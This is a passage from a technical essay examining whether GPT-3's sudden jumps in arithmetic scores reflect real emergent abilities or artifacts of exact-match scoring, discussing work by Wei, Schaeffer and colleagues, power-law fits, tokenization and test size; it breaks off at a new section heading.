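Wei and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the jumps. They took three tasks in which the model writes its own answer: modified arithmetic, transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet, and a task on the periodic table. They plotted the results under every measure BIG-Bench provided. Some of these, such as BLEU and ROUGE, give partial credit for words or runs of words that match the reference answer. The sharp rise remained under every measure.

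The check is weaker than it sounds, because these measures mostly score answers word by word. The answer to a sum is a single number, so a near miss scores zero under ROUGE. The name of a chemical element is also a single word. Wei and colleagues left word unscrambling out of the comparison because word-level credit made no sense there, and the same objection seems to apply to two of the three tasks they kept. They also list one of those two, the periodic-table task, among the tasks that improve smoothly.

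Transliteration is the better test because a longer answer can be partly right. But even a score that gives partial credit can change a lot when accuracy changes a little. In a simulation by Schaeffer and colleagues, one version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5% to 10%. The partial-credit check therefore shows that exact match alone didn't produce the jump in transliteration, but a finer measure might still reveal steady improvement, especially in arithmetic, where nobody had yet given credit for individual digits.

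Cross-entropy loss is a finer measure than the task scores, and on the six tasks that Wei and colleagues tried with LaMDA, it was already improving before the scores rose. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the error rate started to drop. Wei later stressed that this change in slope was still large for phonetic transliteration, while for modified arithmetic the loss was slightly smoother than the score.

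The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and their falling loss is harder to interpret because it fell for the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give less extreme probabilities. For example, a small model that puts 99% on one of two options at random has an average loss of about 2.3. A larger model that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.69, but it is no better at telling which answer is right. In the LaMDA results, the average probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially. The early fall in loss on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the small models were gradually learning to choose correctly.

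Wei also defended exact match as the right measure for a sum. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. That is a good reason to care when the score jumps, but it doesn't show whether the underlying skill had been growing all along.

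## How can a scoring rule turn gradual improvement into a jump?

Exact match can hide steady progress because it counts an answer of several tokens as correct only if every token is right. If the correct answer has k tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^k. Schaeffer and colleagues built their explanation of emergent abilities on this formula.

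| Chance of getting a token right (p) | Exact match, one token | Exact match, five tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. It is roughly the token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. The true distance is a little larger, since an answer can also be too long or too short. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first increase adds 14 points to the exact-match score, while the second adds 42.

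The curve p^k is smooth, but it can look like a jump on a graph of scores against model size if p rises quickly enough as models grow.

### When only the top choice counts

The formula p^k assumes that the program picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so a token with a 30% probability is picked 30% of the time. Many tests instead take the model's most likely answer, which makes the score on each question all-or-nothing, even when the answer is a single token.

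If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 45% to 55%, its multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, because the grade depends only on which option the model considers more likely. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

As a model improves, its answers to different test questions change from wrong to right at different points. If the probabilities of the right options are spread evenly between 40% and 50%, and a larger model adds 10 points to each, the test score rises from 0 to 100%. If they are spread evenly between 10% and 70%, the same improvement raises the score only from 33% to 50%. Scoring the most likely answer therefore produces a sharp jump only when the questions are about equally hard for the model. Scores on real two-option tests also start near 50% rather than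 zero, because a model without the relevant knowledge still gives the right option the higher probability about half the time.

Scoring only the top choice also weakens the link between loss and score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a later paper by Schaeffer and other co-authors (2025), which gives this as the reason it is hard to predict what the largest models will be able to do.

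### Adding model size to the formula

To connect p with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the loss on each answer token follows a power law, (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are constants. They offer this as an illustration and do not insist on the exact form. Since the loss is −ln p, the chance of getting one token right is exp(−(c/N)^a), and the exact-match score is

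exact match = exp(−k(c/N)^a)

Because k(c/N)^a equals (k^(1/a) × c/N)^a, a k-token answer behaves exactly like a one-token answer with a larger c. On a graph with a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer shifts the curve right by ln(k)/a without changing its shape, and the curve's steepness depends only on a.

The table shows two increases in parameter count. Raising exact match from 10% to 90% takes 21.9^(1/a) times as many parameters, and reaching the same score on a five-token answer as on a one-token answer takes 5^(1/a) times as many.

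| Exponent a | Growth from 10% to 90% | Extra growth for five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 4 × 10¹⁷-fold | 1.6 × 10⁹-fold |
| 0.5 | 480-fold | 25-fold |
| 1 | 22-fold | 5-fold |
| 2 | 4.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 10 | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the first exponent for text in general. At that rate the rise would be invisible in the GPT-3 family, even though its largest model is 1,400 times the size of its smallest. The last exponent comes from the slides of a 2026 reading group on the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. The slides use it to show how abrupt the curve can look.

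Longer answers do not make the curve steeper, but graphs of this model usually show the sharpest rises for the longest answers because a graph covers a limited range of sizes. With an exponent of 0.5, a one-token score might rise from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 93% at 100 billion, while the five-token score would rise from 3% to 71%. These are two stretches of the same curve, although the first looks like an old ability getting better and the second like a new one appearing.

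The same reasoning applies to partial credit, because the share of tokens that a model gets right follows the one-token curve. Changing from exact match to a count of wrong tokens therefore makes improvement visible in smaller models, but under this formula the rise is no more gradual. If a is small, the two scores rise at such different model sizes that the token count may improve across the whole model family while exact match stays at zero. If a is large, they rise at nearly the same size.

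Real benchmark scores can follow a curve like this. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted −ln(accuracy) = A/C^α, where C is training compute, to scores on twelve benchmarks from models with up to 17 billion parameters. They chose this formula partly because some of their curves were S-shaped, and a plain power law for accuracy cannot produce that shape. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that chance counted as zero. *Universal scaling law* (2026) gets a similar S-shape by fitting a power law to the logarithm of (accuracy − chance)/(1 − accuracy). In both formulas, one constant sets where accuracy rises and another sets how steeply.

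### What GPT-3's scores imply

Run backwards, the formula turns an exact-match score into a loss: −ln(score) is the total loss on the answer. GPT-3 solved 8.4% of three-digit additions at 13 billion parameters and 80.4% at 175 billion, so the loss on an answer fell from 2.48 to 0.22. That is an 11.4-fold fall for 13.5 times as many parameters, and the exponent is

a = ln(11.4) / ln(13.5) ≈ 0.93

The number of tokens cancels out. With the rounder figures of "under 10%" and 80.2%, the fall is at least 10.4-fold and the exponent is at least 0.90.

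The exponent for text in general, 0.076, is about a twelfth of this. If the loss on sums had fallen at that rate, it would have dropped only from 2.48 to 2.03, and the largest GPT-3 would have solved 13% of the three-digit additions. Reaching 80% would have taken a model with about 10²⁴ parameters. Under this mathematical model, the loss on arithmetic must have fallen far faster than the average loss on text, so exact-match scoring alone did not create the jump.

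The comparison is slightly unfair because text loss has a floor above zero. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), the most widely used formula is now L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the amount of training data and E is the floor. A sum has only one right answer, so its loss should have a floor close to zero. It is fairer to compare the loss on sums with the part of the text loss above the floor, which shrinks proportionally faster than the total.

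The formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives a text loss of 1.96 at 13 billion parameters and 1.60 at 175 billion. If the lowest achievable loss, or floor, were 1.0, the loss above it would have fallen from 0.96 to 0.60, an exponent of 0.18. An exponent of 0.93 would require a floor of about 1.57, about 0.03 below the loss of the largest GPT-3. A floor therefore probably explains only part of the gap between the exponents.

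The same calculation works for the other tests. TriviaQA, the general-knowledge test on which GPT-3 improved smoothly, serves as a comparison.

| Few-shot test | 13 billion | 175 billion | Fall in −ln(score) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit subtraction | 52.4% | 98.9% | 58-fold | 1.6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 9.2% | 94.2% | 40-fold | 1.4 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.4% | 80.4% | 11-fold | 0.93 |
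| Four-digit addition | 0.4% | 25.5% | 4.0-fold | 0.54 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.05% | 9.3% | 3.2-fold | 0.45 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 7.05% | 29.2% | 2.2-fold | 0.30 |
| TriviaQA | 57.5% | 71.2% | 1.6-fold | 0.19 |

TriviaQA's exponent is well above 0.076, so a task can improve faster than text prediction in general without any jump. The exponent for multiplication is not far above TriviaQA's, but those for short additions and subtractions are much higher. Two-digit addition is missing because the largest model made no mistakes on it, but between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters the score rose from 11.9% to 55.5%, which gives an exponent of 1.9.

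### One power law or two?

A single exponent does not fit all eight models. Extending the three-digit addition curve downwards with an exponent of 0.93 gives 1.0% at 6.7 billion parameters, close to the actual 0.9%. At 2.7 billion it gives 0.002%, but that model solved 15 out of 2,000 problems, or 0.75%. Between the 125-million-parameter model and the 6.7-billion-parameter one, the exponent is only about 0.08. That estimate is rough because the two models solved just 3 and 18 problems, but it is far below 0.93.

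The small models' low scores may come from lucky guesses. A model that knew the answer only to within a hundred and guessed the last two digits would be right about 1% of the time. In that case, we could tell little from the scores about whether the small models were learning to add.

The other explanation is that the rate of improvement really changed at around 7 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Caballero and co-authors explain emergent abilities as a change from one power law to another, which would make them real and not a product of scoring. Krajewski and colleagues fitted both kinds of curve to smaller training runs and used them to predict larger ones. The single power law's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and those of the version with a break were off by 2.5. But they fitted the single power law only to runs that scored at least 5 points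 above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The apparent break in GPT-3's three-digit addition lies below that cut-off, so their result is little evidence for or against it.

### How far to trust the exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors on different tokens are not independent. This does not matter for a single sum with sampled answers, because a language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. The total loss is therefore exactly −ln(probability) of the whole answer.

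The formula can also be wrong when applied to many sums, because it calculates the average score from the average loss, a step that Schaeffer and colleagues call "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". If a model gives half the answers a probability of 1 and the other half a probability of 0.01, its average score is about 50%, but the formula predicts 10%.

An extreme case shows roughly how much this could change the estimate. Suppose that GPT-3 models have zero loss on the sums they solve and the same loss on every sum they don't. The average loss is then proportional to the share of unsolved sums, which fell from 91.6% to 19.6% on three-digit addition. That 4.7-fold fall gives an exponent of about 0.59, which is lower than 0.93 but still almost eight times the figure for text.

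The bigger weakness is assuming that answers are sampled. GPT-3's scores came from a search for the most probable continuation, so a small gain in the correct answer's probability could have turned a wrong answer into a right one. If the loss on sums had fallen only as fast as the loss on text, a correct answer with a probability of 30% at 13 billion parameters would have had a probability of 37% at 175 billion, which could have been enough to overtake a wrong answer that had been slightly more probable.

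But to explain the jump, 72% of all the three-digit additions would have had to flip in this way. About four in five of the sums that the 13-billion-parameter model got wrong would have needed to be near ties, whether they involved no carrying or three carries. That seems unlikely, although ruling it out would require the probabilities that the models gave to right and wrong answers, which the published scores do not include. Taking the top answer probably made the jump steeper than sampling would have, but it seems unlikely to account for most of it.

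### Tokens are not digits

The number of digits in the answer is probably not the right value for k. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, point out that GPT-3's tokenizer does not split numbers digit by digit, and conclude that whatever method of addition GPT-3 learned probably doesn't work digit by digit either.

What partial credit can reveal depends on how the answer is split into tokens. If 1053 is a single token, k is 1 and 1054 is as wrong as 7, so counting wrong tokens gives no more information than exact match. If it is two tokens, such as 10 and 53, then under the formula the chance of getting each one right is the square root of the score. For three-digit addition, that is 9% at 6.7 billion parameters, 29% at 13 billion and 90% at 175 billion, which is still a steep rise. With four tokens, one for each digit, the figures would be 31%, 54% and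 95%, which would look much more gradual. To see steady progress on short sums, a researcher may have to compare digits rather than tokens.

The exponents in the table are unaffected, because all the GPT-3 models read the same sums through the same tokenizer, but comparisons between sums of different lengths can be affected. The largest model's scores on three-, four- and five-digit addition correspond to losses of 0.22, 1.37 and 2.38. If every token were equally hard, a five-digit addition would need about eleven times as many answer tokens as a three-digit one, which is impossible because its answer has at most six digits. The longer sums must also be harder per token, perhaps because the tokenizer splits long numbers at places that do not line up.

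Forcing each digit into its own token changes p as well as k, so it does not isolate the effect of k. Akyürek and Akyürek put separators between the digits in their prompts to a version of GPT-3 trained on code. Given only worked examples, the model then failed at additions it had handled when the numbers were written normally.

### Zero correct answers do not mean zero ability

A test with too few questions can also make small models look worse than they are. A model with a true success rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of failing 100 problems in a row, so a score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. A score of zero out of 2,000 is compatible with a rate of 0.15%. Akyürek and Akyürek used 100 pairs of numbers for each length, and the original GPT-3 tests used 2,000.

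Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as one divided by the number of questions. Resolution matters most for long answers, because the chance of getting all k tokens right, p^k, shrinks quickly as k grows. Suppose a larger model raises the per-token accuracy p from 0.1 to 0.3 on five-token answers. Exact match rises from 0.001% to 0.24%. On 100 problems, both models would most likely score zero, while on 2,000 the larger one would get about five right. Grading each token separately would reveal the improvement with far fewer problems. The answers to 100 problems contain 500 tokens, and the two models would get about 50 and 150 of them right.

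GPT-3's five-digit addition test, with 2,000 problems, is too small to measure low success rates precisely. The six smallest models solved none, so they may have been improving below 0.15% or not improving at all. The 13-billion-parameter model solved one, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.001% to 0.28%. That uncertainty alone allows an exponent between 0.35 and 0.60.

The small size of the test does not explain the jump in three-digit addition. All the smaller models solved at least a few problems, so a larger test would measure their low scores more precisely but would not close the gap between 8% and 80%.

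### Is the logarithmic axis to blame?

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) notes that researchers usually plot emergent abilities against the logarithm of training compute. A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold increase the same width, so it turns a straight line into a curve that is flat at first and then rises steeply.

Carter (2023), in *There are no "emergent abilities" in LLMs*, argued that this accounts for GPT-3's arithmetic. On an ordinary axis, GPT-3's scores on BIG-Bench's modified arithmetic task looked fairly straight. Carter also fitted an exponential curve to the six smallest models' scores. It predicted 5.43% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 7.1%. That is a reasonable forecast of one step, but an exponential curve eventually passes 100%, so it can't describe the whole rise.

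The straight line is less impressive than it looks because, on a linear axis ending at 175 billion parameters, the other seven models sit in the leftmost 8% of the graph. A line from a cluster of low scores to one high score will nearly always seem to fit. For three-digit addition, a line from zero to the largest model's 80.4% gives 6.0% at 13 billion parameters and 3.1% at 6.7 billion, where the actual scores were 8.4% and 0.9%. For two-digit addition, a similar line fits badly, giving 7.4% at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 scored 55.5%.

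Wei replied to such objections that the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on an ordinary axis, though harder to read. He also argued that a logarithmic axis is appropriate because developers increase model size by multiples. This seems right. The cost of training grows with size, so the practical question is how much better a model gets when it is two or ten times as large, and a logarithmic axis shows that.

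A logarithmic vertical axis would show improvement among small models more clearly, since a rise from 0.15% to 0.9% would look as large as one from 15% to 90%. But it can't show a score of zero, which small models often get.

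## What did the 2023 "mirage" study find, and does it cover the arithmetic case?

All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but the formula p^k can't show that this happened in the published cases. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for evidence by grading the same arithmetic answers in two ways, sorting the jumps reported on BIG-Bench by scoring rule, and deliberately producing jumps in networks that process images. Neither of their two arithmetic tasks was three-digit addition.

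### Two arithmetic tasks, each graded twice

The researchers chose the GPT family because outsiders could query it. In March 2023 OpenAI's public interface offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The paper calls these models the InstructGPT/GPT-3 family, after OpenAI's name for GPT-3 models it trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two solved examples, whereas Brown and colleagues had used fifty. The models answered once by choosing the most probable token at every step and once by sampling tokens according to their probabilities.

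The formula led Schaeffer and colleagues to three predictions, one of which was that grading with partial credit would remove the jump. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low in the smaller models and rose sharply in the largest. When they graded the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token edits needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. Because the answers were identical, any difference between the two graphs must come from the grading.

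The researchers also predicted that the small models would score above zero. They generated more test problems and found that all four models scored above chance on both tasks. This was already known for multiplication, since even the smallest GPT-3 had solved 1.35% of the original 2,000 problems. The result for four-digit addition is more informative, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model had solved none of the original problems.

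Finally, exact-match accuracy should fall roughly geometrically as answers get longer, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length. Both happened, at least approximately. This is weaker support, because longer answers usually come from harder problems, such as 87 × 64 rather than 3 × 2, so accuracy would fall with length even if the formula were wrong.

### BIG-Bench, sorted by scoring rule

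If a model family really acquires an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under every reasonable scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues applied the emergence score to BIG-Bench's 39 preferred rules and found possible jumps under at most five of them. They then used Wei's hand-labelled list, in which jumps appeared under four. Exact match and the multiple-choice grade, which depends only on the model's top choice, accounted for more than 92% of the labelled cases.

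The "five out of 39" figure is less decisive than it sounds because it counts scoring rules, not tasks. Some of the 39, such as "gender_minority_stereotype_score", seem written for a single task, and a rule that grades only one or two tasks has little chance of producing a jump. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used exact match or the multiple-choice grade. If those two rules were used for 90% of all tasks, they would account for about 90% of the jumps even if scoring had no effect. The paper doesn't compare their share of the jumps with their share of the tasks.

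Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gave the right option. The jumps disappeared, but the sample was tiny. In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci count only three tasks and note that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not jumped under the multiple-choice grade either.

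A smooth Brier curve is also ambiguous because, like a falling loss on multiple-choice questions, it may come partly from larger models being less overconfident, even if they are no better at telling which answer is right. The Brier score also doesn't always remove a jump. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and co-authors still found jumps in Brier scores when they plotted them against training loss.

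### Jumps made to order

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden abilities in vision models, so they tried to create some by changing the scoring.

The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as they widened the layer that holds the compressed image. They then defined a score as the share of test images with an error below a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the same networks seemed to suddenly become able to reconstruct images.

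In another experiment, the researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on single digits rose gradually with network size. When they gave credit only for correctly classifying every digit in a set of up to ten, the rise became steep, as p^k predicts, especially on a graph with few network sizes. They got a similar result with transformers that classified short sequences of handwritten characters.

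These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself. They don't show what causes a jump in a language model, because a real change in behaviour would produce the same kind of graph.

### What the study claims

The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. In the NeurIPS version, Schaeffer and colleagues write that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They accept that other abilities may appear abruptly because the underlying improvement really speeds up at some model size.

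They are also interested in a suggestion by Michaud and co-authors that predicting text requires many separate small skills, and that larger networks learn more of them. A task that needs several of these skills would become possible only when a network has them all. On this view, a jump in performance on a task could be real even if the overall loss fell smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues made bolder claims in some earlier statements. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities, "not fundamental changes in model family behavior". In the conference version, they wrote only that the choice of metric can explain the observations, and that no fundamental change is required. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".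 That article also reports 29 metrics, while the paper reports 39.

By September 2024 he was more cautious. "I think the jury is definitely still out," he said in Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), adding that models might have emergent abilities after all. For him the main lesson was that anyone predicting a model's abilities has to consider together how the model improves, how that improvement affects the metric, and how much test data there is.

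Later summaries tend to drop these qualifications. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness of emergent abilities contested, but describes the study's underlying measures as following "a smooth, predictable power law across scales". Schaeffer and colleagues assumed a power law to illustrate their argument and did not fit one to the arithmetic results.

### Is partial credit any use for a sum?

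Wei's main objection was that people who ask for a sum want the right answer, so exact match is the proper metric. He added that benchmarks shape what researchers try to improve, which is a reason to measure what people want.

Schaeffer and colleagues largely concede this. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgements have a threshold. They don't object to exact match either, as long as the test has enough questions to measure low scores. So there is less disagreement than there seems to be, because a jump in correct sums matters to users even if the wrong answers had been getting steadily closer to correct.

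*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) puts the objection more philosophically, arguing that drawing a different graph does not change the fact that a model has gained an ability. That is true, but nobody disputes that the largest GPT-3 could add and the smallest could not. The dispute is about what happened at the sizes in between. Havlík also thinks it would be unfortunate if the existence of an emergent ability depended on how steep a curve was. But steepness matters to anyone who wants a warning before an ability arrives.

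Wei has a better general argument against the scoring explanation. On some tasks, scores fall as models grow and then rise sharply, and he doubts that a different metric would smooth this out. The formula supports his doubt. Since p^k always increases with p, a real fall in exact match means that accuracy per token also fell, so scoring alone can't produce the dip. But GPT-3's addition scores have no such dip beyond small wobbles among the weakest models, so this argument doesn't help with arithmetic.

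### Which scores will jump, and when?

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the study does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," she said.

Metrics that require a whole answer to be right, or that look only at the top choice, are the likely candidates for sudden jumps. Predicting the model size at which a jump will occur is harder. For exact match, a researcher would need to know the accuracy per token of models that don't exist yet.

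Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the edit distance of all four GPT models and described the result as smooth and predictable. They did not fit a curve to the three smaller models and use it to predict the largest model's edit distance. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition was "much more predictable than people give it credit for". This may well be right, because a curve that is already changing is easier to extend than one that is flat at zero. But the study didn't test that claim, only whether the curves looked smooth afterwards.

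Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict when exact-match accuracy would rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could when he wrote his reply.

### Are the regraded curves smooth?

Berti and colleagues re-examine the graphs and are not convinced. They see irregularities in the edit-distance curves at answer lengths of one, three and four digits for multiplication, and four and five digits for addition. They also object that the original comparison between the formula and the results is purely visual, with no error bounds or statistical tests.

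A curve can be irregular without rising suddenly, and with so few models a bump could be noise. Their complaint about the missing statistics is harder to answer, because "smooth" describes how a graph looks, and two groups have disagreed about whether the same graph is smooth.

Berti and colleagues make a similar point about the larger test sets. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted exact match on a logarithmic vertical axis and wrote in the caption that emergent abilities "evaporate upon using better statistics". As Berti and colleagues read the plot, exact match on the longer answers still climbs from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model, and the logarithmic axis only makes the climb look mild. They are right that a steep rise remains. The extra problems showed only that small models sometimes succeed, which rules out a switch from no ability at all.

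Edit distance also doesn't measure how close an answer is numerically. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Conversely, if the answer is 1000 and a model writes 999, it is off by one, but every digit needs correcting. Berti and colleagues conclude that the metric captures similarity of text, not skill at arithmetic.

Edit distance is a reasonable way to check whether a model's outputs changed abruptly, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues set out to test. But it is a poor way to check whether the model was gradually learning to add, because a model can also lower its edit distance by learning how many digits a sum usually has or by copying the leading digit of the larger number.

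Berti and colleagues also cite tasks on which performance still jumps under metrics that give partial credit. One is French-to-English translation, which Steinhardt had found to improve suddenly under BLEU. Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the literature contains discontinuities even with continuous metrics or single-step predictions.

BLEU is a bad example, however. It takes the geometric mean of the shares of single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that match, so the score is zero if no run of four words matches. Schaeffer and colleagues note that even a perfect three-word answer can therefore score zero. A model's translations could improve word by word for some time before their BLEU score moved. The bend Wei found in the loss on phonetic transliteration is better evidence, since loss has no such threshold.

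### Tasks with many steps

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the study's mathematics but rejects the conclusion that all emergent abilities are a mirage. On the blog Windows on Theory, he compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a short period. Both measurements are correct, and clearing the hurdle is a real requirement of the task.

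Many useful tasks fail if the model makes a single mistake. In a chain of reasoning with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish correctly 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. All-or-nothing grading fits these tasks, because partial credit would hide how often the model finishes correctly.

A defender of the mirage explanation can reply that the jump is still predictable from accuracy per step, but Barak argues that we often don't know what the steps are, especially before anyone has solved the task. So even with a precise forecast of a model's loss, we may not be able to predict which new tasks it will be able to do. This seems right for open-ended reasoning, though a model that can notice and correct its mistakes doesn't need to get every step right the first time.

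Addition is an unusually easy case by this standard. People know how to break a sum into digits and carries, so researchers can at least measure those parts, whether or not the model works that way. The jump in usefulness was also smaller than the jump in scores. The largest GPT-3 still got about one in five three-digit additions wrong, which made it too unreliable to use as a calculator.

### Can four models show that a curve is smooth?

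Schaeffer and colleagues list three reasons why gradual improvement might look sudden: harsh metrics, small tests, and too few large models. Having too few large models leaves wide gaps in the graph, which hide any gradual climb. But the same gaps would also hide a sudden change, and their own arithmetic experiment has this problem.

The study's four models differ in parameter count by successive factors of 3.7, 5.2 and 26. The 13-billion-parameter model, the first in the GPT-3 family to add two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, was not available. Clear improvement across the first three models would rule out a curve that stays flat until the last one, but four points can't show whether the change between the last two was gradual or sudden. If the edit distance had stayed flat from 6.7 to 50 billion parameters and then dropped sharply, the graph would have looked the same as if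 it had fallen steadily from 6.7 to 175 billion.

Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on luck in training. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and co-authors trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes on tasks that included addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into a cluster that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. Individual runs differed sharply, but the probability of landing in the successful cluster rose smoothly with size.

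In a similar experiment, Zhao and co-authors continued the training of existing language models in 80 runs and still found separate clusters when they measured loss instead of accuracy. A curve with one run per size can therefore look smooth or sudden depending on which runs happened to succeed. This is a problem for any conclusion drawn from GPT-3, including the conclusion that its jumps were real. Havlík calls for experiments on many more models, increasing gradually in size.

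### What follows for three-digit addition

Koyejo and his collaborators reran two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Quanta Magazine describes GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition and then wrongly reports that they tested "the same task" with partial credit. Three-digit addition is in the study only through BIG-Bench's "modified arithmetic", one of the tasks on the hand-labelled list, and for that task they counted scoring rules without regrading the answers.

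If partial credit reveals progress on four-digit sums, it should also reveal progress on three-digit ones. The smaller GPT-3 models probably wrote many answers that had some correct digits but scored zero under exact match. The important question is whether the number of wrong digits fell steadily as the models grew.

The published scores don't include per-digit accuracy, but the formula p^k gives a rough estimate of it. The table uses the original few-shot scores and assumes that all digits are equally hard and that errors are independent. It also assumes that three-digit sums have four-digit answers and four-digit sums have five-digit answers, which is true of about half of them.

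| Parameters | Three-digit addition, exact match | Estimated wrong digits out of four | Four-digit addition, exact match | Estimated wrong digits out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.45% | 3.0 | 0.05% | 3.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 2.9 | 0.00% | no estimate |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 2.8 | 0.15% | 3.6 |
| 13 billion | 8.40% | 1.8 | 0.40% | 3.3 |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 0.2 | 25.5% | 1.2 |

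On three-digit addition, increasing model size 19-fold, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, reduces the average number of wrong digits by about 0.2, while the next 26-fold increase reduces it by more than 2.5. If these estimates are roughly right, partial credit would have made the jump less sharp without removing it, and the bend in the curve would have been visible even with the four model sizes that Schaeffer and colleagues had.

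The last column is a reason for caution because it shows a similar bend on four-digit addition, where the 2023 study reported smooth improvement. The curve may have been less smooth than reported, as Berti and colleagues argue, or the models queried in 2023 may have differed from those tested in 2020. The formula may also underestimate the small models. On three-digit addition, a model that gets all but the last two digits right and guesses those two is correct only 1% of the time, but it averages about 1.8 wrong digits, not the 2.7 that the formula gives.

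So the study shows that a jump from 8% to 80% in exact match is a poor measure of how much the answers improved, but it does not show that GPT-3's three-digit addition improved gradually. The answers probably also got better unusually fast somewhere above 7 billion parameters, since the scores imply that loss fell much more steeply on sums than on ordinary text. Counting the correct digits in the original models' answers to the same 2,000 problems would test this directly, though there would still be no data for models between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

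## Do abilities appear when loss falls below a threshold?

Results from later models suggest that there is no particular size at which a model learns three-digit addition. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave three-digit additions to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which got all of them right with one solved example in the prompt. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 98.5% right. Both were base models, with no extra training in arithmetic or in following instructions. The larger 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model never scored above 15.4% on three-digit addition with any prompt.

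These sums were easier than GPT-3's, however. Baeumel and colleagues wanted to study each digit separately, so they left out sums that involved carrying or had a four-digit answer. Only about 11% of the possible GPT-3 problems would have passed that filter. The 13-billion-parameter model could have scored its 8.4% by solving about three-quarters of those and failing everything else.

GPT-J is a fairer comparison, and it solved almost ten times as many two-digit additions as a GPT-3 model of similar size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model also beat the largest GPT-3 on the exam benchmark MMLU. They attribute this to more training text and better filtering.

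Training compute is a better measure than size because it also accounts for the amount of text, but not its quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using each year's published training recipe. Over that period, better data raised benchmark scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes raised them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 1/30,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3, so the figures may differ for large models.

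### Thirty models and one collection of text

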